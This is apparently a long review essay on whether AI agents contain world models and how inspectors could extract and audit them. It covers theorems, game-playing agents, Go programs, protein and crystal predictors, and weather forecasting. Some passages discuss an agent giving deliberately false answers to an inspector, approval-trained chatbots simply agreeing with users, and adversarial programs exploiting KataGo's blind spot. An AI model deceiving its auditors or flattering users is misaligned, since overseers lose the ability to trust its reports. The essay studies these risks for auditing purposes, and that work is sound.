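Lu and colleagues also explain why they want an outside reference. Suppose the robot keeps pushing a swollen door when it should go round. An inspector who assumes that the robot is competent will conclude that the door opens fairly often. The paper proves more generally that if an agent falls well short on a set of goals, any world model that makes its behaviour look competent must be wrong about at least one transition, and it gives a minimum size for the error. A robot with an accurate model but a faulty planner could also push the door in the same way.

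### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

Theorem 1 covers only agents that act deterministically and see the full state. Many trained agents randomize their actions or see only part of the state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to them.

A randomising agent needs a failure rate below one half. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between the inspector's two options, and then pursues its choice perfectly, it succeeds half the time, because the chances of the two options add up to 1. It can therefore have a failure rate of at most one half on these questions without knowing anything about the door. Below one half, it has to favour the likelier option whenever the gap is large enough, so the inspector looks for the point at which its preference changes sides. With *N* tries, the error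 is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For 50 pushes of the planed door and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic robot. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

The same bound holds for agents that see only part of the state, and even for a robot that sees nothing. The goals set no deadline, so a blind robot can move at random and will eventually come back to the door and push it. Its only real decision is its first move, for which it has to know which number of door openings is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if slow success counts for less than quick success, as it does in nearly every real task.

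The extension also requires goals about the true state of the world, even if the agent can't observe that state. If the goals refer only to the agent's observations and every state looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Requiring goals about the true state is a serious restriction in practice. For example, someone has to be able to detect damp in wood to train or test a robot on goals about it.

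Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals the agent must master. In the 2025 proof, "at most 25 openings in 50" covers a vast number of orders of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only choices between two streaks, like those in the 2025 experiment, and still gets an error that shrinks as $\log N/N$. For imperfect agents, this proof again assumes a failure rate below one half, which few agents are likely to achieve on long streaks.

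### Whether an inspector could rely on the model

Someone has to name the states before any of these results can be used for safety. Suppose a door opens half the time when dry and a fifth of the time when damp. If the inspector's list leaves out damp, the estimate might be 0.35, which is wrong in both conditions. For agents that rely on features people have no name for, Levine describes a first answer from Wentworth and Lorell, who study conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into each other. Where those conditions hold, people and agents could at least compare their concepts.

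The failure rate is harder to check. A robot that achieves a goal 45% of the time has a failure rate of 0.1 if the best possible robot would succeed 50% of the time, but 0.5 if the best would succeed 90% of the time. To find out which, the inspector seems to need the transition probabilities that the method was supposed to provide.

Richens and colleagues prefer to assume competence rather than a world model because "competence can be measured". There is a good argument for this. No robot succeeds more than 100% of the time, so one that achieves a goal 90% of the time has a failure rate of at most 0.1 on it, whatever the door is like. On the inspector's either-or goals, a nearly perfect robot succeeds about half the time or more, so the inspector could tell from its record that its failure rate was no higher than about 0.5. For 50 pushes of the planed door, Theorem 1 would then limit the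 error to about 0.09, and the inspector wouldn't have needed a model at any point.

But the robot would have to carry out the goals, and avoiding that was the main reason to ask only for its first move. Thirty runs of a 50-push goal take 1,500 pushes, and anyone who counted how often the door opened would typically know its probability of opening to within about 0.01. Modeling one door is therefore easier than establishing that the robot understands it.

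Spot checks make more sense for a whole building. The inspector could extract the full table, pick 100 entries at random and measure them directly. If all 100 are accurate enough, the inspector can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the table is badly wrong, without knowing the robot's failure rate. The 2025 experiment gives some reason to expect good results because its average errors were low, although the researchers could calculate those errors only because they had generated the environment themselves. In a table of 5 million entries, however, 3% is 150,000, and these could include every dangerous transition. Rare accidents also take the longest to measure.

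The inspector must also trust the robot to answer every question as well as it can. No failed delivery would reveal a bad answer, since nobody makes the robot carry out the goal. The robot could answer badly without being deceptive, because Harwood and colleagues find the theorem's goals unnatural, and a robot trained on parcels may be bad at questions about 350 openings in 500. Levine adds that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its world model from behaviour alone. A robot that rams doors might wrongly predict that ramming is harmless, or it might predict the injuries correctly and have no goal of avoiding them.

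An inspector could disguise the questions as ordinary work and make the robot carry out a random sample of them. This should catch careless answers, and it makes deliberately false ones riskier for the robot. But it works only for outcomes people can check, and the reporter in the diamond vault could pass every such test.

Lu and colleagues propose a more modest use that avoids most of these problems. People would test the agent in a trusted setting whose dynamics they know, then let it rely only on the transitions that passed. A hospital could do this with a dozen important doors. It would learn where the robot's knowledge is sound, but it would have to model those doors first.

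### How many questions it would take

The extraction method for the 2024 theorem on causal models assumes unlimited queries that return the agent's exact probability of choosing each action, but a real inspector sees one action at a time. Levine asks how many observed actions it would take to recover the causal structure and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number grows as the agent gets worse. This mathematical problem is still open, and Levine suggests starting with environments that have only two variables.

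The same issue arises for the robot that chooses at random, though it looks easier to handle. By Cifuentes' inequality, if one option has a 70% chance of success and the other 30%, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must pick the better one at least 82.5% of the time. Repeating the question about 20 times would normally reveal its preference. When the options are closer, the robot's preference may be weak, but a mistake about it also distorts the estimate less. Still, for a table of 5 million entries, asking every question 20 times would raise the total from 45 million questions to 900 million.

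## Game-playing agents: learning with and without a model, and reading out what they know

Researchers can check many things in a game that an inspector in a hospital would have to take on trust. They know the rules exactly and can replay a position as often as they like. They can also train a model-free and a model-based agent on the same game and measure how long each takes to play well.

### From Atari to Minecraft

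DQN, a model-free agent from DeepMind, uses Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. After about 38 days' worth of play at each game, it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. Five years later Agent57, a model-free successor, beat the standard human score in every game of a larger set of 57.

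DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learns a model and plans with it. Before each move, it tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the most promising one. It set records on Atari and matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of those games, while MuZero had to learn how moves play out.

The Dreamer agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and none of the rival methods did. OpenAI's earlier model-free agent, VPT, needed human recordings and about 230,000 hours of its own play to make diamond tools. But DreamerV3 played an easier version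 of the game, with simplified crafting and faster mining.

Dreamer 4 learned without playing. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then trained the agent inside that model (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Over 1,000 games of an hour each, the agent obtained a diamond in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. A policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model and imitated the same recordings directly made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never obtained a diamond.

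### Data, scores and generality in 2026

Model-based agents have a reputation for needing less data than model-free ones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that a basic model-free method uses each observation once and then discards it, while a model keeps what the observation revealed about the environment.

The theory gives model-based methods a smaller advantage than this suggests. Suppose an agent has to estimate the value of every action to within $\varepsilon$ in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by $\gamma$. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the minimum number of samples that any method needs, and the number that ordinary Q-learning needs in a hard case. Leaving out smaller factors, these are

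$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$ = 0.99, ordinary Q-learning may need 100 times as many samples as a model-based method. But a model-free version of Q-learning that reduces the noise in its updates can close the gap.

The usual practical test is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average person. To limit the influence of a few very easy games, researchers often average only the middle half of the results. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares several agents this way:

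| Agent | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Model-based | 0.49 |
| STORM | Model-based | 0.64 |
| DIAMOND | Model-based | 0.64 |
| BBF | Model-free | 1.05 |
| The paper's own method | Model-free | 1.07 |

In November, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) improved BBF by training five copies and averaging their estimates. With a lighter training schedule than usual, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation.

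The comparison omits EfficientZero V2, a model-based descendant of MuZero. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported higher mean and median scores than BBF's, so neither approach has a clear lead among the best agents. Results also vary greatly by game. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 scored 20,300 in *BattleZone*, compared with 4,880 for the paper's own Q-learning method, but 10 in *Breakout*, compared with 17.

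Model-free agents caught up partly by reusing their data. DQN updated its network once for every four steps of play, while BBF at its best makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many. BBF also trains its network to predict its own future internal representations, so the network has to learn something about how the game changes. Researchers call BBF model-free because it never plans with these predictions, but it isn't a pure example of learning without a model.

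People still learn new games much faster than either kind of agent. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested people and agents on simple grid games whose rules they had to work out. People solved 75% of the levels, and a model-free relative of DQN solved 28%. Both that agent and EfficientZero V2, which learns a model, needed orders of magnitude more experience than people did. The learned model seemed to help once EfficientZero V2 had beaten a level, since it could win again in a median of 40 steps, compared with 32 for people and 189 for the model-free agent.

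An older program called EMPA solved 64% of the levels by learning a symbolic model of the rules from play and planning with it. Its designers had, however, supplied a vocabulary of possible rules. The best language model in the study solved 65% without that vocabulary.

The largest savings come from giving an AI system the written model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, had a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra read the source code of each game and write a program to play it. These are the steps of play that each approach needed to reach an 80% success rate:

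| Task | Model-free agent | Model-based agent | Coding agent with the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | Not reached in 10 million | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| StarCraft battle, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |

People can read the resulting policies. In another StarCraft battle, for example, one rule normally makes a unit retreat when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units. The approach was weaker at movements that need precise continuous control. On a set of simulated running tasks with fixed data, its programs averaged 59.9, while the best conventional method averaged 80.6.

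This is good evidence against the claim that agents will outpace models, but only for environments that are programs, not for places like hospitals. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, a method that uses a language model to help infer the world model from observations. After three episodes in a small four-room maze, Pinductor succeeded 80% of the time, while DreamerV3 and a model-free agent starting from scratch both scored zero after 1,000 episodes. DreamerV3 reached 91% when it also received demonstrations. The maze is far simpler than a real building.

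Model-based agents also have a good record on generality. DreamerV3 played Minecraft with the agent's default settings. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that one agent with a shared world model reached 110.4% of the human score on Atari 100k, where researchers usually train a separate agent for each game. But general-purpose language models are now the most versatile players. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that the team defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, 27 hours and 14 minutes after its first program. This result isn't directly comparable with those of agents that learn to use a mouse and keyboard from pixels.

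### Why a model-based agent can still be hard to audit

A model-based agent contains a model that an auditor could query, but how much the auditor learns depends on what the developers trained that model to predict.

MuZero converts the screen into a list of numbers, $z^0$. Given this list and a possible action, its model outputs a new list, $z^1$, and an expected reward, and it can repeat the step for further actions. From each list, the network also predicts the total reward to come, called the value, and the moves that its search is likely to favour. Training compares these predictions with real play and with the results of the search:

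$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\text{reward error}_k+\text{value error}_k+\text{policy error}_k\big)$$

No term in this sum compares $z^k$ with the screen $k$ steps later. In *Breakout*, the list has to contain whatever helps predict the score, but it doesn't have to record the ball's position in a form that a person could find.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains this kind of training through *value equivalence*. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies if they predict the same values for those policies, even if they differ in every other way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small model may therefore be good enough for some policies but inadequate as a simulator. Suppose two routes through a game level take equally long, but the agent knocks over a vase on one of them. If the score ignores vases, a value-equivalent model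 can treat the routes as identical, in which case an auditor can't use it to find out whether the vase gets knocked over.

MuZero's model often fails to predict even values correctly. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on *Breakout*. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave. The predictions were accurate for a step or two, but the errors grew with longer sequences, even when the agent's own policy chose the actions.

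The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was less clear in *Breakout*, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

He and colleagues then let the agents plan without the learned policy that usually steers their search towards familiar moves. With the true rules, this unguided search could find good moves. With the learned model, it worked to some extent in the pole-balancing game and failed completely in the other two. The policy therefore seems to keep MuZero away from actions that its model predicts badly. Those are the actions an auditor has to ask about to find out what would happen if the agent did something unusual. The study covers the original MuZero design, and later versions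 with extra training signals may have better models.

A 2026 experiment suggests that the problem extends well beyond MuZero. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five strong model-based agents and froze their world models. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, then had it play real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21:

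| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in its frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the simulated games, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason. The team repeated the test on all 26 Atari 100k games for every agent except DIAMOND. For each agent tested, the new policies did worse in at least 22 games. The exact differences are uncertain because each original agent was trained only once, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

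Corrections from the real game can at best partly explain how an agent becomes strong by practising in such a poor model. During normal training, the agent keeps returning to the real game, and the new data corrects the model wherever the current policy goes. A policy trained from scratch in a frozen model gets no such corrections and may exploit the model's mistakes. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't.

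Some newer designs are also harder for people to inspect. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model that predicts 1,024 internal numbers instead of the 12,288 in a small colour image. It trains in 38 hours, compared with 98 for DIAMOND, which predicts the image itself. But people can't watch JEDI's predictions as pictures, as they can with DIAMOND's.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, which plans using two networks. One generates a video of what a skilled player would make happen next, and the other works out which action would produce that change. When it learns from recordings with labelled actions, Mirror obtains a diamond in 5.5% of Minecraft games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. A person can watch the plan, but can't directly query the system about what would happen if the agent did something else.

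In principle, the two networks do determine an answer. If $o$ is what the agent has seen so far, $o'$ is the next image and $a$ is an action, then

$$P(o'\mid o,a)=\frac{P(o'\mid o)\,P(a\mid o,o')}{P(a\mid o)}$$

The video network supplies the first factor in the numerator, and the action network supplies the second. Suppose that in the videos a sticking door opens on the next step 45% of the time, that it opens only after a push, and that skilled players push 90% of the time. A push then opens the door with probability 0.45 × 1 / 0.9 = 0.5. But if skilled players never ram the door, the formula for ramming gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. As with MuZero, the model is least helpful about the actions that would most worry an auditor.

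Dreamer 4 shows that a more useful model is possible. People can play inside its simulation with a mouse and keyboard, and one player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. An auditor could try an action in the simulation and watch the result, though the simulation retains only the last 9.6 seconds and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. The model is arguably ahead of the agent here, since the agent rarely gets as far as obtaining a diamond.

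### Is a policy easier to learn than a model?

Whether model-free agents can get ahead of models depends partly on which is simpler, the best policy or the environment. It can be either.

In a simple hypothetical game, the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each turn the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the game subtracts 1. So 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The player earns a point on every turn when the number is at least 0.5. For a small fee, the player can also add 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, just after the doubling. This addition doubles on every later turn, so it reaches 0.5 on the tenth turn, counting the one on which the player pays. The fee is worth paying only if the number would otherwise have been below 0.5 on the tenth turn.

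Someone who knows the rules can find the best move by doubling the number ten times. But a rule that goes directly from the number to the best move is very complicated, because the best move switches between paying and not paying 2,047 times as the number rises from 0 to 1. If the addition takes 20 turns to matter, the best move switches more than two million times.

This game comes from *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020). They prove that the rules stay simple while the number of pieces in the best policy grows exponentially with how far ahead the player has to look. A policy with far fewer pieces earns substantially less reward. The difficulty applies to networks of limited depth that output a move directly, since a deep enough network could do the repeated doubling itself.

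*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Hanlin Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) covers a broad class of environments whose transitions and rewards fit in small logic circuits with a fixed number of layers. It proves that any circuit with a fixed number of layers that computes the best Q-values for these environments must be exponentially large. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, networks also approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than the best Q-values. The theorem doesn't cover policies, which can be simple even when the exact Q-values aren't.

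Neither paper shows that models are simpler than policies in general, and a counterexample is easy to construct. Suppose a game has a panel of 1,000 lamps, each of which switches on or off according to an intricate rule involving all the others. The player earns a point for pressing A when the first lamp is on and B when it is off. The best policy fits in one sentence, but a full model has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible panels. Since the player only needs to look at the current panel, the theorem about general agents doesn't imply that a perfect player contains a model of the lamps.

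Board games are closer to the doubling game, because their rules fit on a page but nobody can write down the best policy. Chatbots that learn from user ratings are closer to the lamps. Human beliefs and moods are very hard to model, but simply agreeing with the user earns good ratings. The claim that agents will outpace models is most plausible in cases like this, where an agent doesn't need to be especially clever because a simple policy earns high reward in an environment that is hard to model.

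### Finding plans inside a model-free Sokoban agent

Besides questioning an agent from outside, as in the 2025 theorem, researchers can look inside its network to find out what it knows. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent had no world model or search procedure, but its network had a memory and could do several rounds of calculation before each move.

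The team guessed that a planning agent would track two things for each square of the board: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. These recovered both directions much better than similar probes that saw only the board. The probes also showed the agent extending and revising its planned routes as it calculated.

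A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also tested whether changing the plans changed what the agent did. On levels designed with a short route and a long one, they edited the network's internal activity to represent the long route. The agent then usually took it, although edits to its own route worked more reliably than edits to the boxes' routes. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. Both results support the view that it was planning.

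This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce an implicit world model, because a plan for moving a box has to reflect how pushes affect it. But the study covers one type of agent in one game, and the researchers knew what to look for. Each square of the board corresponded to a position in the network, which made the plans much easier to find. It would be far harder to guess in advance how a chatbot might represent a plan to keep someone talking.

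### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers can also look for knowledge that people don't have yet. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of chess, so its hidden knowledge is about which positions and plans are good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

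Researchers searched for patterns in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of top human players to filter out ideas people already used.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then solved a set of chess positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. However, each saw only a few dozen positions, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could be due to chance, practice, or getting used to the style of the puzzles.

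The result is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn from a superhuman network even when nobody can put the lesson into words. But an audit would need much more, because an auditor is mostly looking for AlphaZero's mistakes, and this method finds its strengths, in the form of useful, teachable patterns.

### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

Go is unusually well suited to auditing. Its written rules are a perfect model of the game, and anyone can download and test KataGo, the strongest open-source program, for free. Even so, a serious weakness went unnoticed until researchers deliberately searched for one, about six years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

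In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs can easily beat it. In its most effective attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo continues to rate its position as winning until it is too late to prevent the capture. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading programs.

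KataGo's network misjudged the positions its moves would lead to, and its search didn't look far enough ahead to correct the mistake. It could still predict what each move would do to the board, because it plans with the true rules. Those rules let anyone test KataGo in any position, but they don't help choose among the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. The companies behind the approval-trained chatbots lacked a model of their users, but having a model of the environment isn't enough to audit an agent. A Go auditor has both the policy and a perfect transition function, and still has to find the opponent that brings out the failure.

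The rules did make the search possible, since the attacker could practise on a huge number of simulated games at no risk to anyone. An inspector searching for a hospital robot's weaknesses in the same way would need a simulator that was accurate even in strange situations, where the learned models above tend to fail.

Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested extra training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first defence and about 80% against the other two. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same surrounding trick, so the defenders couldn't train away a kind of mistake they already knew to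 look for.

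## Proteins, crystals and weather: prediction without a written theory

Richens and colleagues support their worry with two AI systems from fields whose rules are far harder for an auditor to use than the rules of Go. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and GNoME predicts which crystals are stable. Both are predictors rather than agents. Because they are also models that people built, they are odd evidence that our ability to model the world will fall behind. They better support the narrower claim that learned simulators can get ahead of written models.

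### What AlphaFold 3 and GNoME predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines which other molecules it binds. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, takes the protein's sequence and a description of any other molecules present, such as DNA or a drug. It outputs a position for every atom.

Its developers trained it on structures determined by experiment. During training they added random noise to the atoms' positions, and the network learned to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the protein's sequence and by related sequences from other species. The related sequences help because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch.

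Abramson and colleagues, who developed AlphaFold 3, tested it on 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, all newer than its training data. In 76% of them, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms (a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms) of the right position. Vina, an older program that scores positions with approximate physics, did so in 52%, even though it started from the protein's true structure.

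GNoME, which Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searches for new crystals. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements has lower energy. For example, a candidate with an energy of −2.05 electronvolts per atom is stable by 0.05 if the lowest-energy competing mixture has −2.00. GNoME generates candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts their energies. A slower physics calculation checks the most promising ones, and the results go back into the training data.

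Over several rounds, the share of selected candidates that passed the physics check rose from under 6% to over 80%, and the network's average error fell to 0.011 electronvolts per atom. The search added about 381,000 stable crystals to the roughly 48,000 already known. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures by the time the paper came out.

A crystal can pass the check without being a useful material. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were credible, new and useful. Many entries contain rare radioactive elements. The physics calculation also gives every atom a fixed place, whereas real crystals often mix similar elements at random, so some of the "new" crystals may be ordered versions of known ones.

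Crystals are also a poor example of a domain that people can't model, because GNoME's training data come from approximate solutions to the equations of quantum mechanics, which are about as good a written model as science has. The network reproduces those solutions much faster than solving the equations would. Proteins are a better example. Physicists can write down the forces between atoms reasonably well, but following every atom until a large protein folds takes too much computation, and nobody has a short set of readable rules that predicts its shape.

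AlphaFold 3's accuracy is harder to judge on molecules that resemble its training data. *Readout of intrinsic and induced DNA shape by homeodomain transcription factor complexes* compared its predictions for 11 proteins with laboratory structures of the same proteins bound to DNA. The predicted and measured widths of one of the DNA's grooves had an average correlation of 0.84. The paper attributes this agreement mostly to these protein-DNA complexes being in the training data.

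Protein models have become much larger. In May 2026 Biohub, the research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, released a set of them and a map of 1.1 billion predicted structures, and called the result "a world model of protein biology", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). In the narrow sense of the term, a world model of proteins would have to predict what happens when someone changes a protein.

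### Whether the networks learned the physics

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. One test protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged parts of the protein hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place.

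The researchers removed most of what holds ATP in the pocket by replacing the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four networks still put ATP there, in nearly the same position. The researchers then filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that leaves little room for ATP. The predictions changed somewhat but were still biased toward the old site, and some had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

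The expected outcomes come from chemical reasoning, and the study didn't make the altered proteins to confirm them. But a prediction with overlapping atoms is wrong however the real protein behaves. The networks may make these errors because their training data included almost no examples of a molecule failing to bind, since a laboratory can publish the structure of a complex only if the complex forms. The delivery robot's simulator had the same problem when its records contained only gentle pushes.

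*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a related fault in predictions for single proteins. The predicted structures stayed the same when they should have changed according to physics. The paper also reports failures in the networks' confidence scores, which users normally rely on to spot bad predictions.

With proteins, it's hard to say what the right physics would look like inside a network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) chose planetary orbits, where the right physics is one short formula. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were very accurate.

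Accurate forecasts don't require the formula, though. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the team trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet, then looked at the forces it predicted elsewhere. If its knowledge of orbits was organised around Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest correctly. The team then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predicted forces followed. The resulting formula made no physical sense, and different samples of solar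 systems gave different formulas.

The test may be a little unfair, because the network never needed forces to predict positions and might hold equivalent information in a form that brief extra training doesn't bring out. But Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the same world model, so the test seems to measure something useful. People can predict where Mars will be next month without Newton's law, but to predict where an asteroid will go after a spacecraft pushes it off course, they need either the law or data on asteroids that someone has pushed.

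### Weather as the best case for a learned simulator

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a written model and a learned simulator side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on decades of weather data. AIFS predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, repeating the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

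ECMWF put the first version of AIFS into operation in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, and Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, compare the two systems:

| Forecast | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
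| Most variables, medium range | Errors typically 5–15% smaller |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Temperature near the ground | 10–15% more skill overall, but worse in mountainous areas |
| Large temperature errors in winter, five days ahead | Typically 10–20% fewer outside the tropics |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially smaller errors |
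| Strength of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, because the forecast storms are too weak |

The IFS's temperature forecasts have improved by about 1% a year on average, so AIFS's advantage equals a decade or more of ordinary progress. But the IFS isn't the strongest benchmark for temperature, since the German weather service's physics-based ensemble is more accurate for the first four days in Haiden's comparison.

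AIFS still depends on physics. Satellites and weather stations leave gaps, and the physics-based IFS fills them by combining the observations with its own short forecast. AIFS starts every forecast from the result and was trained on an archive that ECMWF produced in a similar way. A major IFS upgrade in 2026 changed those starting conditions. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with them, its temperature errors rose by up to 20%, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. The team removed most of the added error by training the second version on data from the new system, though ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* still shows some loss of skill in the Arctic.

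Developers have also built a few written rules into AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes limits that keep the network's outputs physically possible, such as a ban on negative rainfall. These limits substantially improved its rain forecasts. The second version of AIFS also gets the rising and sinking air of the tropics right, which the first did not, but Clare and colleagues say this did not translate directly into better verification scores. The first version had therefore scored well despite a mistake in its physics, much as the planetary network predicted orbits accurately despite its own.

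### Why forecasters can trust a network they can't read

ECMWF can score a five-day forecast five days later, against thousands of weather stations, without understanding how the network produced it. Collecting the data carries no risk, since the weather happens anyway and the forecast doesn't affect it. When a chatbot causes harm slowly, its developer can't score the outcome as quickly and gets the data only after users have been harmed.

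For ensembles, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasts for being both close to the truth and honest about their uncertainty. For $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an actual value $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

and lower is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 22°C. An ensemble of two forecasts, 20°C and 24°C, is off by 2 degrees on average and gets 1 degree back for its spread, so it scores 1. If both forecasts say 24°C, the average error is the same but there is no spread, and the score is 2. If they say 10°C and 34°C, the score is 6, so an ensemble can't win by being vague.

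This sort of checking works for common events. An event that happens at a station once in 1,000 days takes nearly three years to turn up on average, and a single event makes it hard to tell a good forecast from a lucky one. Pooling data from thousands of stations helps, but nearby stations record the same storms, so their results aren't independent.

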